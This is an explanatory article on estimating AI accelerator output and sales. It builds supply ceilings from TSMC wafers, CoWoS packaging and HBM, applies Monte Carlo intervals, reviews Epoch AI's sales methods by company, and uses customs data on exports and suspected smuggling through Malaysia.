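Epoch AI puts packaging yields at 95–99% for CoWoS-S, the older version, and assumes somewhat lower yields for CoWoS-L, the more complex version that joins Blackwell's two dies. TSMC claims more than 98% for packages with interposers of 5.5 times the reticle limit, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*. At a packaging yield of 95%, a wafer of 800 mm² dies makes 62 × 0.67 × 0.95 ÷ 2, or about 19.7 two-die accelerators. Epoch AI's full range of die yields would give 15 to 25.

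### One accelerator through all three inputs

This example uses an accelerator similar to Nvidia's B300, with two 800 mm² dies on a 5 nm-class process and 288 GB of HBM in eight stacks. The die area is an illustrative round number, but the supply figures are those for the fourth quarter of 2025.

**Logic.** TSMC earned $10.08 billion from its 5 nm family that quarter. At Epoch AI's central price of $17,500 per wafer, that amount would buy 576,000 wafers. Those wafers would yield about 11 million accelerators, at 19.7 per wafer.

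**Packaging.** Linear interpolation between the year-end midpoints gives 202,000 CoWoS wafers for the quarter. To find how many packages fit on a wafer, Epoch AI estimates the interposer's size from the layout of its dies and memory stacks. Two 25 × 32 mm dies, one above the other, take up 32 × 50 mm. Each memory stack measures 11 × 11 mm, so four along each side bring the width to 54 mm. With small gaps between the parts, the interposer is about 56 × 51 mm, and 16 fit on a wafer in rows of 2, 4, 4, 4 and 2. The dies-per-wafer formula would give fewer than 12, but it works poorly for such large rectangles. With a 95% packaging yield, 202,000 wafers support about 3.1 million accelerators.

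**Memory.** The estimated 747 million GB would fill 2.6 million packages with 288 GB each. After packaging losses, 2.5 million accelerators remain.

| Input | Supply in the quarter | Working accelerators per unit | Accelerators supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm logic | 576,000 wafers | 19.7 per wafer | 11 million |
| CoWoS | 202,000 wafers | 15.2 per wafer | 3.1 million |
| HBM | 747 million GB | 1 per 303 GB | 2.5 million |

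Memory gives the smallest number, so it sets the ceiling at 2.5 million.

The three rows assume that this accelerator gets the world's entire supply of each input, which never happens. The assumption is especially unrealistic for logic, because phone and PC makers buy most of the wafers. It is safer to calculate how many wafers the accelerators would need. Making 2.5 million accelerators would take about 125,000 wafers, or 22% of the 5 nm total. If AI companies couldn't get that many, logic would become the limit. How much of each input they actually obtained is a separate estimate that depends on sales and inventories.

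The gap between the packaging and memory limits is small enough that changing one assumption can close it. At $12 per GB instead of $15, the same HBM revenue would imply enough memory for 3.1 million accelerators, almost exactly the packaging limit. If each package held 192 GB, the figure Epoch AI uses for the B200, there would be enough memory for 3.7 million accelerators, and packaging would limit production to 3.1 million.

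Packages are also getting larger. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC plans interposers 14 times the reticle limit, or about 12,000 mm², for 2028. Only three square interposers of that size could fit on a 300 mm wafer, compared with 16 in the example. But designers may not use the largest size available. The German blog post *Nvidia Rubin Ultra*, citing SemiAnalysis, reports that Nvidia planned a version of Rubin Ultra with four compute dies in one package but dropped it because the package warped. An estimate of packages per wafer based on the original plan would now be far too low.

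The calculation gives the number of accelerators that enter packaging during the quarter and turn out to work. Most of these reach customers in the next quarter. Epoch AI assumes about eight weeks between packaging and sale, and assigns two-thirds of the packaging for each quarter's sales to the previous quarter. If the flow is steady, about 1.6 million of the 2.5 million accelerators would therefore be sold in the first quarter of 2026. For logic, Epoch AI's methodology assumes ten weeks from finished wafer to sale, but its list of common questions gives 12. A ten-week lag puts 77% of the wafers in the previous quarter, and a 12-week lag puts 92% there.

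### From ranges to an interval

Almost every number in the example has a range, and the forecaster needs to know the combined range. Setting every input to its worst value and then to its best gives a range that is far too wide, because the errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction.

Epoch AI's central estimate of memory's share of component costs in the fourth quarter of 2025 is 63%, and it gives both kinds of range for that share. If only the cost of memory varies within its 90% range, the share runs from 60% to 67%. If memory is at one end of its range and logic, packaging and other components are all at the opposite end of theirs, the share runs from 54% to 73%. If the four costs are independent and each has a 5% chance of being at least that extreme in the required direction, the chance that all four are is 1 in 160,000.

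Monte Carlo sampling avoids the problem. The analyst gives each input a probability distribution instead of a single value. A computer then draws a random value for each input from its distribution, runs the calculation, records the answer and repeats this thousands of times. Here are two possible draws for the accelerator above.

| | First draw | Second draw |
|---|---|---|
| HBM price per GB | $14 | $12 |
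| CoWoS wafers | 195,000 | 185,000 |
| Packaging yield | 94% | 96% |
| Accelerators the memory supports | 2.6 million | 3.1 million |
| Accelerators the packaging supports | 2.9 million | 2.8 million |
| Ceiling | 2.6 million | 2.8 million |

Logic capacity supports far more accelerators in both cases. Epoch AI uses 10,000 draws for its own dataset. With 10,000 results sorted from smallest to largest, a 90% interval runs from about the 500th to about the 9,500th.

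Sampling the factors gives a narrower interval than combining their extremes, as a simpler case shows. Suppose an estimate of 2.5 million is the product of three independent factors, each with a 90% range from its central value divided by 1.2 to that value multiplied by 1.2. Setting all three to their low ends, then all three to their high ends, gives a range of 1.4 to 4.3 million. If the factors follow lognormal distributions, which are symmetrical in ratio terms, sampling gives a 90% interval of about 1.8 to 3.4 million.

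Sampling also corrects the overestimate that tends to result from taking the smallest of several central estimates. Suppose packaging is equally likely to support 2 million or 4 million accelerators, and the same is true of memory, independently. Output reaches 4 million only if both inputs are high, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it is 2 million, so the average is 2.5 million. An analyst who used only the average for each input would forecast 3 million. The overestimate tends to be larger when two inputs are close to each other, as packaging and memory are here.

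The interval is reliable only if the distributions and the links between them are. If one analyst's optimism about Nvidia influenced both the CoWoS figure and the memory figure, the two will probably be wrong in the same direction, and drawing them independently makes the interval too narrow. Packaging yield also links all three inputs through their formulas, so each draw must use the same yield for all of them, as the table above does.

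Impossible results can help reveal errors. Epoch AI's central estimates for the first quarter of 2025 put CoWoS supply and its use by four chip designers so close together that in many draws the designers used more CoWoS wafers than TSMC could process. In those draws, the supply estimate, the usage estimate or the timing must be wrong. The problem almost disappears for 2025 as a whole.

### Testing a published conversion

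Readers can also use the formulas to check other people's figures. Chiam and colleagues estimated that phone makers would account for 437,000 wafer starts at 3 nm in 2026. They calculated that if TSMC gave 25% of those wafers to AI companies, it could make about 0.7 million more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7. With 5% of the wafers, it could make about 0.1 million more Rubin GPUs or 0.3 million more TPUs.

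A quarter of 437,000 wafers is about 109,000, so the estimate implies 6.4 Rubin GPUs per wafer. The 5% case gives 4.6 only because the 0.1 million figure is heavily rounded, so the two results are consistent.

Rubin has two compute dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026). Their exact area is uncertain, but the German blog post describes the dies in this family as close to the reticle limit. Assuming the full limit of 858 mm² is cautious, because smaller dies would raise the count. The formula gives 57 dies per wafer. At 0.05 defects per square centimetre, 65% of them work, and with a 95% packaging yield each wafer supplies about 18 GPUs. The 109,000 wafers would make 1.9 million GPUs, nearly three times the published figure.

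Several things could explain the difference, but which of them do is conjecture.

Low yield could account for part of it. Yield alone would explain 6.4 GPUs per wafer only if 24% of the dies worked, which is less than half the bottom of Epoch AI's range. A yield of 50%, which is possible for a very large die early in production, would still give 13 or 14 GPUs per wafer.

The estimate may also cover the other 3 nm chips that a Rubin system needs. Chiam and colleagues list the Vera processor, the NVLink 6 switch, network switches and the signal-processing chips in optical links. If a new GPU is useful only with its share of these chips, some of the reallocated wafers must be used for them. To explain the whole gap, they would have to take up almost twice as much wafer area as the GPUs, which seems too much. A Vera Rubin rack has one Vera processor for every two GPUs, so even if each processor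 took as much wafer area as a GPU, the count would fall only from 18 to about 12.

The two explanations together would be enough. If half the dies work and the supporting chips use as much wafer area as the GPUs, each wafer supplies about 6.8 GPUs.

Timing is another possible explanation, but only if the estimate excludes chips finished after 2026. Making an accelerator from a blank wafer takes roughly 22 to 32 weeks, so if TSMC started the reallocated wafers evenly through 2026, only 38–58% would become finished accelerators by the end of December. Counting only those would reduce 18 GPUs per wafer to between 7 and 10. Chiam and colleagues give no deadline for what the wafers "would enable", so their estimate may well include chips finished in 2027.

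A shortage of memory or packaging probably doesn't explain the gap. Chiam and colleagues mention both as additional requirements after giving the GPU figures, which suggests the calculation covers only logic. Counting each die as a separate GPU doesn't explain the gap either, since it would halve the number of complete packages and double the gap.

The TPU figure works out to 13.7 chips per wafer, about twice as many as for Rubin. A delay or defect rate that affected both products equally could not produce that difference, so at least part of it must come from the area and number of dies in each chip, or from the supporting silicon that each system needs.

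A forecast of Rubin output depends far more on the choice between 6 and 18 GPUs per wafer than on the 4–13% disagreement over how many 3 nm wafers TSMC ships. The figure of 6 is better when the same pool of wafers must also supply the processors and switches. If an analyst has already subtracted the wafers for those chips, using 6 would count them twice, and 13 to 18 is more reasonable until Nvidia or an independent teardown gives the die's area and someone reports its yield.

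## Counting accelerators from company accounts and customs records

A ceiling on accelerator output is most useful alongside an estimate of how many accelerators companies sold. The main public source for that estimate is AI Chip Sales, a dataset that Epoch AI released on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder. It now covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon. Each row gives the number of units of one chip model sold in one quarter, a 90% range for most entries, the total in H100-equivalents and an approximate cost. The downloadable file can change daily, according to You, Somala and Edelman's *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, so analysts should save the version they use.

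Epoch AI tries to count chips that have reached the buyer and are ready to install, whether or not they are running yet. Its method varies by company because each discloses different information. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in its Amazon figures.

### Nvidia: revenue divided by price

Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue every quarter, with separate figures for compute and networking. Epoch AI starts from compute revenue and assumes that 95–99% of it comes from hardware, with software and cloud services making up the rest. Nvidia doesn't consistently publish sales by chip, so Epoch AI uses remarks from earnings calls to split the revenue between chips. It then divides each chip's revenue by an estimated average price to estimate how many were sold.

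In Nvidia's 2025 fiscal year (February 2024 to January 2025), for example, compute revenue was $102.3 billion. If 3% of that came from software and cloud services, hardware brought in $99.2 billion. Nvidia reported $11 billion from Blackwell chips, all in the last quarter. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, brought in about 13% of revenue. Nearly all the rest came from the H100 and H200, both from the Hopper generation. The table uses Epoch AI's central prices and compares the results with the calendar-year figures in the January 2026 data behind Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

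| Chip | Revenue, fiscal 2025 | Price per chip | Chips, fiscal 2025 | Epoch AI, calendar 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $75.3 billion | $28,200 | 2.67 million | 2.67 million |
| H20 | $12.9 billion | $12,200 | 1.06 million | 0.96 million |
| B200 | $11.0 billion | $37,200 | 0.30 million | 0.20 million |

The exact match for the H100 and H200 is partly luck, because the fiscal year leaves out January 2024 and includes January 2025. That shift also explains the difference for the H20, which Nvidia began shipping in February 2024, so the fiscal year has one more month of sales than the calendar year, or roughly 100,000 chips.

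Converting fiscal quarters to calendar quarters matters more for Blackwell because Nvidia was still increasing production. Epoch AI assumes that sales were constant within each fiscal quarter. About two of the three months in Nvidia's last fiscal quarter fell in 2024, so this assumption assigns two-thirds of the quarter's 295,000 Blackwell chips, or 197,000, to that year. Epoch AI's figure is 201,000. If monthly shipments had instead risen in the ratio 1:2:3, only half of the chips, about 148,000, would have shipped by the end of December.

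A cruder mistake is to read "fiscal 2025" as calendar 2025. That would put Nvidia's compute revenue for the calendar year at $102.3 billion, when it earned $111 billion between February and October alone.

Chip prices are harder to determine than revenue, partly because Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers. By one estimate, an eight-chip H100 server costs 38% more than its chips alone, so the other parts make up about 28% of its price. If Nvidia sold every chip in such a server, dividing revenue by the bare chip price would overstate the count by 38%. However, according to an estimate in a 2023 article, Nvidia's own servers brought in only 20% of its data-centre revenue, because companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most of the rest. The extra parts would then account for 28% of 20%, or less than 6%, of that revenue.

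Epoch AI uses a wider and somewhat higher price range, $25,000–32,000 for an H100 or H200 in 2024, rather than modeling this correction separately. Some reports put the H100 at $20,000–25,000 late that year. At $23,000 per chip, the same $75.3 billion would buy 3.27 million chips, 23% more than in the table.

Using the price of a complete system causes the opposite error. SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 Blackwell chips, costs $3.2–3.5 million, or $44,000–49,000 per chip. Some of that money counts as networking revenue, and some goes to other companies that supply parts. Epoch AI therefore uses $33,000–42,000 per chip. Dividing Blackwell's $11 billion in revenue by $47,000 would give 234,000 chips, about a fifth too few.

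### Testing the model against Nvidia's own figures

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave totals for both generations outside China through October of that year. He put Blackwell at 6 million GPUs, but he was counting dies. Each package has two, so the comparable figure is 3 million packages.

| | Nvidia | Epoch AI's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
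| Blackwell | 3 million | 2.54 million | −15% |
| All chips | 7 million | 6.84 million | −2% |
| H100-equivalents, at 2.5 per Blackwell | 11.5 million | 10.65 million | −7% |

The close match in the total number of chips makes the estimate look more accurate than it is, because overcounting the weaker chip cancels most of the error from undercounting the stronger one. The errors cancel less when the total is measured in computing power.

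The Hopper comparison is also not fully independent. Epoch AI raised its price ranges for 2024 and 2025 partly because of Huang's disclosure, since lower prices would have implied too many chips. Huang also said Nvidia earned $100 billion from those 4 million chips, or $25,000 each, whereas Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion in revenue to Hopper. Some of the difference could be rounding, server parts or the L40, a cheaper data-centre chip that the model leaves out. One analyst forecast that the L40 would bring in only $2–3 billion in 2023, so it probably explains little of the gap.

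Blackwell is the better test, and rounding can't explain the model's error there. The model estimates 2.54 million chips, or about 5.1 million dies, which Huang would have rounded to 5 million rather than 6 million.

Epoch AI suggests it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell. Moving the revenue from the 0.3 million excess Hoppers would add about $9 billion to Blackwell, enough for another 220,000 chips. That would close about half the gap, but Nvidia's remarks about the split in 2025 were fairly specific, which leaves limited room for such an error.

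The prices may also be too high. Epoch AI priced every Blackwell as part of a GB200 or GB300 system, but Nvidia also sells cheaper B200s and B300s, and an even cheaper B100. Epoch AI's central prices imply about $100 billion in Blackwell revenue. That revenue would cover 3 million chips only if the average price were about $33,000, near the bottom of the GB200 range, instead of $39,000. Adding the extra $9 billion from Hopper raises the required average to about $36,000. A combination of the two errors is therefore more plausible than either alone.

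Epoch AI left the discrepancy unresolved and kept its Blackwell prices. Its model also has to cover periods and chips for which Nvidia gives no totals. Huang's figures can't be used to check the estimates for those, or the split between quarters.

### Google: Broadcom's revenue divided by a constructed price

Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it buys, but Broadcom, which handles their physical design and orders them from TSMC, reports its AI chip revenue. That revenue was $12.2 billion in Broadcom's 2024 fiscal year. Broadcom said custom accelerators made up about 65–70% of the total, or $8–8.5 billion, and networking the rest. Meta, the other large customer, reported spending $987 million with Broadcom, which leaves $7–7.5 billion for Google. Epoch AI estimates Google's 2025 spending at about $12 billion.

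The price per TPU takes more work because neither company publishes one. Epoch AI adds up the costs of the logic die, HBM, packaging and other parts, then applies an estimate of Broadcom's gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs:

**price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)**

A TPUv7 costs Broadcom about $5,000 to make. At a 60% margin, Google pays $5,000 ÷ 0.4 = $12,500. Adding 60% to the cost instead would give $8,000, and dividing revenue by that price would make the estimated number of chips 56% too high. Epoch AI considers margins of 50–65% plausible, which would put the price between $10,000 and $14,300. Two outside estimates of the price, $12,000 and $13,000, fit Epoch's model, but a third, $8,000, doesn't.

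An analyst also has to know which TPUs Google bought. With $12 billion, it could buy 2.9 million TPUv6e chips at $4,100 each or 1 million TPUv7s at $12,000. The v6e purchase has nearly three times as many chips, but its computing power is much closer to that of the v7 purchase, at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents compared with 2.3 million. Getting the mix of these two chips wrong therefore affects the estimate of AI compute less than the chip count. This isn't true of mixes that include older models, which offer much less computing power per dollar.

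Epoch AI estimates the mix of TPU models from launch dates, industry reports and conversations with experts. Production tends to switch quickly from one model to its successor, which makes the mix easier to estimate than if several generations overlapped for months.

### Amazon: a disclosure that corrected the estimate

Amazon reports no quarterly revenue for Trainium, its own line of accelerators. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had received 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, and noted in its data that month that it was relatively confident the number for 2024 and 2025 was above 2 million. On 5 February, Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed", which made Epoch AI's estimate of 2.5 million about 1.8 times the announced number.

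Epoch AI had worked largely from data centres, and it later published a version of that calculation as a model. It estimates from satellite images and Amazon's statements that two campuses built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, had about 1 million Trainium2 chips online by the end of 2025. It assumes that those campuses held 70–85% of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips, and that Anthropic used 60–90% of all Trainium2 chips. Dividing the campus count by both shares gives a central estimate of 1.9 million chips in total, with a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million. If the campus count was right, Amazon's disclosure implies that the two sites held about 74% of all Trainium2 chips, near the top of the range that the assumed shares allow. The larger error was probably in the number of chips Epoch AI inferred at other sites, rather than in its campus count.

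A forecast based on packaging capacity came closer. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley used allocations of TSMC's CoWoS capacity to predict that TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. Epoch AI now attributes about 300,000 Trainium2 chips to 2024.

Epoch AI now uses 1.4 million as its total and spreads it over time partly using SemiAnalysis' production estimates. It puts cumulative deliveries at about 750,000 by mid-2025, but it also estimates that the two campuses alone had about 750,000 at that point. If both figures were right, Amazon would have had none anywhere else, so at least one must be inaccurate.

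"Landed" could mean either delivered or operating, and the announcement came five weeks after the end of the year. Epoch AI therefore suggests an error of perhaps 10%. It also leaves out the newer Trainium3 because it found too little evidence about it.

### AMD: one revenue line for two products

AMD's data-centre revenue includes sales of both Instinct accelerators and server processors. The company disclosed that Instinct brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, and that sales of the MI300 series passed $1 billion in the second quarter. Epoch AI estimates the other quarters by interpolating between those figures.

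It estimates that Microsoft and other large buyers paid about $10,000 for each MI300X, and it puts the top of the price range at $15,000. At $12,500 each, a billion dollars buys 80,000 chips, close to its figure of 81,000 for that quarter. The full price range gives 67,000 to 100,000 chips.

The estimates for 2025 are less reliable. AMD took an $800 million charge after new US export controls stopped sales of a chip for China, and demand for another model was poor, so the previous year's revenue split no longer applied. For the third quarter, Epoch AI's documentation gives Instinct's share of data-centre revenue as 35–50% in one passage and 40–53% in another. Data-centre revenue was $4.34 billion, so Instinct revenue could be anywhere from $1.5 billion to $2.3 billion, before accounting for uncertainty about prices.

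### The dataset in late 2026

Epoch AI last updated AI Chip Sales on 24 November 2026. Its current documentation puts sales in 2025 at over 10 million H100-equivalents and the cumulative total at about 20 million, compared with the 15 million Epoch AI announced in January. The two cumulative totals shouldn't be used to calculate growth, because Nvidia's accounts ran only to October 2025 when Epoch AI announced the January figure, and it has since added Cambricon and lowered its Trainium2 count by about 740,000 H100-equivalents.

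The totals include every chip sold since a maker's first year in the dataset, without subtracting chips that owners have retired. They also omit several makers, including Meta, Microsoft, Intel and startups such as Cerebras. Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips, but most were probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. Epoch AI thinks the omitted chips together make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, though it bases this on fairly limited research.

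### From customs codes to countries

Sales figures show how many chips a company sold, but usually not where they went. Epoch AI released AI Chip Imports in October 2026 to estimate where chips go from customs records. It adds estimates of domestic production, because chips made and used in the same country don't appear in those records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including chips made there.

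Customs offices classify goods with numbered codes, whose first six digits have the same meaning in most countries. According to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*, Nvidia puts complete systems under 8471.50 and accelerators, as computer parts, under 8473.30. Both codes also cover non-AI products, so analysts can't use their trade totals to tell an AI server from cheap laptops or to identify the chip inside.

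An analyst therefore has to remove ordinary computers, subtract re-exported goods, and convert the remaining value into a number of chips. The example below uses invented trade figures but a real price. News' *AI-driven profits concentrated at top despite widespread global AI adoption* (2026) reports that the UN's trade and development body values a GB200 NVL72 rack at around $3.3 million, or $45,800 for each of its 72 chips.

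| Step | Value | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Imports under the server and parts codes | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Subtract ordinary computers | $2 billion | $8 billion |
| Subtract re-exports | $3 billion | $5 billion |
| Divide by price per accelerator | $45,800 | 109,000 accelerators |
| Multiply by H100-equivalents per accelerator | 2.5 | 273,000 H100-equivalents |

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the servers contain Blackwell chips. If they contained H100s, at about $35,000 each including the server, the same $5 billion would buy 143,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half as many. The sales data can help check this assumption because they show which chips Nvidia was shipping at the time.

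Figures for ordinary chip imports are not enough for counting accelerators, because they leave out chips that arrive inside a server or phone. Those chips appear under the code for the finished product. According to *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, US companies and consumers must import about 15% of the world's chip production on net. Yet the US recorded only $40 billion of chip imports in 2023, when world chip exports were around $800 billion.

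Servers can also cross more than one border. Mexico's imports from Taiwan rose 146% in the 12 months to June 2026, led by computer servers, which reached $28.4 billion, according to S&P Global (2026). Mexico's server exports have also grown quickly. If a Taiwanese company sends a partly built server to Mexico for completion and a US company then imports it, adding both countries' imports counts the same accelerators twice.

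More detailed codes help with some of this. *Trade in AI-Related Products* uses a language model to identify which 10-digit US codes cover products that serve AI infrastructure, and finds that these products made up 23% of US imports in 2025. But they include other products for building and running data centres, so their total value would greatly overstate imports of accelerators.

Even a perfect import count would show only where the chips are. Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries, and ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that these rentals supply about a fifth of China's compute. If the chips in China are 10% of the world's total and supply the other four-fifths, Chinese companies have access to about 12.5% of the world's total.

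### The gap between Malaysian and Chinese records

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. The two figures should roughly agree because they measure the same trade.

Some mismatch is normal because import values often include freight and insurance, which export values leave out, and goods that leave in December may arrive in January. Neither could produce a sixfold difference. Routing could explain more of it, since importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporters may record only the next stop. If a Malaysian factory sent servers to Hong Kong and a trader then sent them to the mainland, China could record them as Malaysian while Malaysia listed them as exports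 to Hong Kong. To check this, an analyst could look for matching server exports from Malaysia to Hong Kong and Singapore. The servers might also contain no restricted chips.

Smuggling would produce the same pattern if exporters hid the servers from Malaysian customs and Chinese importers declared them correctly. In October 2026, Malaysian officials seized 30 servers with advanced AI chips, worth $12.2 million, that were declared as electric components, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). Officials suspected that a syndicate was using Malaysia as a transit point, but they didn't name the final destination. If a shipment like this got through, it would be missing from Malaysia's recorded server exports.

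Tracing an individual machine gives much stronger evidence, but only about that machine. *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (The Rakyat Post, 2026) reports that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, used serial numbers to establish that a rack of 72 Blackwell chips found in Shanghai had first gone to a Malaysian customer. At around $3.3 million, that rack would account for about 0.1% of the $3.2 billion gap.

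The $3.2 billion gap is enough to buy about 70,000 chips in GB200 racks, or 175,000 H100-equivalents. If it were all H100 servers, it would buy about 91,000 H100s. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers brought 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Even if the whole gap were smuggled accelerators, it would fall short of the low end of that range. The rest would have to come through other countries or in servers hidden from customs at both ends.

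High imports into Malaysia are weaker evidence than the gap. Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of GPUs in the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024, according to Taiwanese data reported in TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). The 16-month total of $11.3 billion is more than three times the two-year gap, but it doesn't show whether the hardware went into Malaysian data centres or on to other countries.

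### How much data-centre counts cover

A forecaster can also count chips at known sites, using company announcements, permits and satellite images. This shows when chips started running and who operates them, but it misses many sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that its dataset captured only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity in early 2025. If the known sites held 1 million H100-equivalents, the world total could be 5 to 10 million. Sales records are far more complete. Epoch AI thinks its sales dataset covers more than 90% of the stock.

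Coverage varies widely between owners. The two Trainium2 campuses held about three-quarters of Amazon's Trainium2 chips because the company had concentrated them in a few very large buildings. Chips spread over dozens of rented halls would be much harder to count.

Coverage also varies between countries, because the dataset captures more clusters where operators publicise them. Simply scaling up the known sites therefore won't give accurate national shares. In charts based on Epoch AI's cluster data, Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds, and they leave China out of the chart of planned clusters because they had too little information.

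## Finding which input limits production

In the ceiling calculation, memory supply limited production of the example accelerator, but the calculation assumed that the accelerator could use the whole world's supply of every input. To find the real limit, a forecaster has to compare how much of each input AI companies used with the total supply. Epoch AI has done this for each quarter of 2024 and 2025. Packaging was the scarcest input around the turn of 2024–25, and memory was the scarcest by the end of 2025. TSMC's 3 nm wafers also ran short in 2026, and people in the industry now disagree about which input is limiting accelerator production.

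### From chips sold to inputs used

The calculation for each input is:

**share used = (input in chips sold + input in unsold chips and parts) ÷ supply**

All the terms have to refer to the quarter when manufacturers used the input, which is usually earlier than the quarter of sale. Epoch AI starts with its sales estimates and calculates the wafers, packaging and memory used for each chip, including waste from failed dies and packages. It then moves the logic back ten weeks and the packaging and memory back eight, which puts about 77% of the logic and two-thirds of the rest in the quarter before the sale. It counts a logic wafer when TSMC finishes it, because the supply estimate comes from TSMC's revenue on shipped wafers. It counts packaging when a chip enters the CoWoS line, and counts HBM at the same time because TSMC attaches it there.

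Inputs are harder to estimate at the end of the dataset because most of those used in late 2025 went into chips sold in early 2026, and not every company's sales for that quarter were available. AMD had published enough to estimate its sales. For Google, Epoch AI took Broadcom's forecast of $10.7 billion in AI revenue, removed 40% for networking and assumed that TPUs made up 85% of the rest. That gave about 441,000 TPUs, with a 90% range of 261,000 to 628,000. For Amazon, it extrapolated from the company's growth in 2025. For Nvidia, it used the value of the unsold chips and parts on the company's balance sheet.

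Companies record this stock at production cost, so an analyst has to divide its recorded value by the cost per chip to estimate the number of chips. An H200 costs about $3,480 to make and sold for around $28,200 in 2024, so dividing by the price would give only about an eighth of the correct number.

Some chips used up inputs but were never sold. When US export restrictions stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote down $1.9 billion of inventory, which Epoch AI estimates was 600,000–700,000 chips. A count based on sales would miss them. Epoch AI's assumed completion dates imply that TSMC began packaging about 47% of them in the fourth quarter of 2024 and the rest in the next quarter, when packaging was scarcest.

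Estimates can also count the same stock twice. AMD's part-finished chips at the end of 2025 largely became its sales in early 2026, so Epoch AI leaves them out. It still adds finished chips that remained unsold in March and an estimate of the HBM among AMD's raw materials.

### The fourth quarter of 2025

Amazon is the simplest case. Epoch AI estimates that it received 335,000 Trainium2 chips in the fourth quarter of 2025 and projects 390,000 for the next one, give or take 30%. The packaging and memory used in the fourth quarter were therefore enough for:

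**⅓ × 335,000 + ⅔ × 390,000 = about 372,000 chips**

The same calculation for logic, with weights of 3/13 and 10/13, gives 377,000. An analyst who ignored the lag would use 335,000, about 10% too few.

The calculation for Nvidia takes more steps because of its inventory. The table estimates how much memory was in its part-finished chips and raw materials. The dollar balances and percentages are Epoch AI's central figures or the midpoints of its ranges. The unit costs are rough figures for a chip like the B300, based on the prices and yields in the ceiling calculation. Each chip costs about $7,200 once it has entered packaging, including $4,500 of memory, and about $900 while it is only a set of dies.

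| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Part-finished stock in January 2026 | $8.8 billion |
| Share that is GPUs (75%) | $6.6 billion |
| Divide by average cost, with 70% of units already in packaging | 1.24 million units |
| Units already in packaging | 870,000 |
| Memory in those units | $3.9 billion |
| Memory in raw materials ($3.8 billion × 75% × 50%), with 70% bought in the fourth quarter | $1.0 billion |
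| Total memory | $4.9 billion |

That total is 44% of the quarter's $11.2 billion HBM market, and it excludes memory in chips that Nvidia had finished or sold. Epoch AI gets 97% after adding that memory and the memory used by the other three companies. This is consistent with its cost estimates, in which memory accounted for about $11 billion, or 63%, of the four companies' $17.4 billion component spending.

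Nearly half of the quarter's supply is thus assigned using one company's balance sheet, dated almost four weeks after the end of the calendar year. If 25% of the memory in part-finished chips had been added in January, the four companies' share would fall from 97% to about 88%. There is also an error in the other direction, because Epoch AI doesn't model the stocks of TPU and Trainium parts that Google's and Amazon's manufacturing partners may hold.

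### How the shortage moved from packaging to memory

| Share used by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon | Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS | 98% | 99% | 84% |
| HBM | 64% | 85% | 97% |

TSMC expanded CoWoS capacity quickly in 2025, and the four companies' share of it fell to 83% in the second quarter and stayed near that level. Their share of HBM rose, partly because newer chips carry more of it (a B300 has 3.6 times as much as an H100) and partly because US export controls removed most Chinese buyers from the market. Nvidia's use of HBM grew by $15.9 billion, from about $8.4 billion in 2024 to $24.3 billion in 2025, while the whole HBM market grew by $17 billion.

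The full-year 2025 figures show how differently the companies use the inputs. Amazon's CoWoS share is the total minus the other three companies' shares.

| | CoWoS | HBM | Advanced logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 59% | 69% | 7% |
| Google | 13% | 8% | |
| AMD | 9% | 7% | |
| Amazon | 7% | 6% | |
| All four | 87% | 90% | 10% |

Outside estimates of CoWoS use are mostly close to Epoch AI's. JP Morgan put AMD's use at 52,000 wafers in 2025, compared with Epoch AI's 55,000. The largest disagreement is over Google, for which Epoch AI estimates 81,000 wafers and JP Morgan lists 96,000 under Broadcom's name. JP Morgan's figure may include chips that Broadcom designed with other customers, such as Meta.

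### Why the logic share is 10%, 11% or 12%

Epoch AI has published two slightly different estimates for logic in 2025. Its methodology gives about 10%, up from 7.1% in 2024, and an earlier calculation gives about 12%.

Most of that difference probably comes from the supply figure. The 12% calculation assumes that manufacturers use logic wafers 16 weeks before a chip ships, so it compares chips shipped in 2025 with wafers made from about September 2024 to August 2025. TSMC made about 3.4 million wafers in that period, compared with 3.8 million in calendar 2025. If AI chips took 383,000 wafers, they would account for 11.3% of the smaller number and 10% of the larger.

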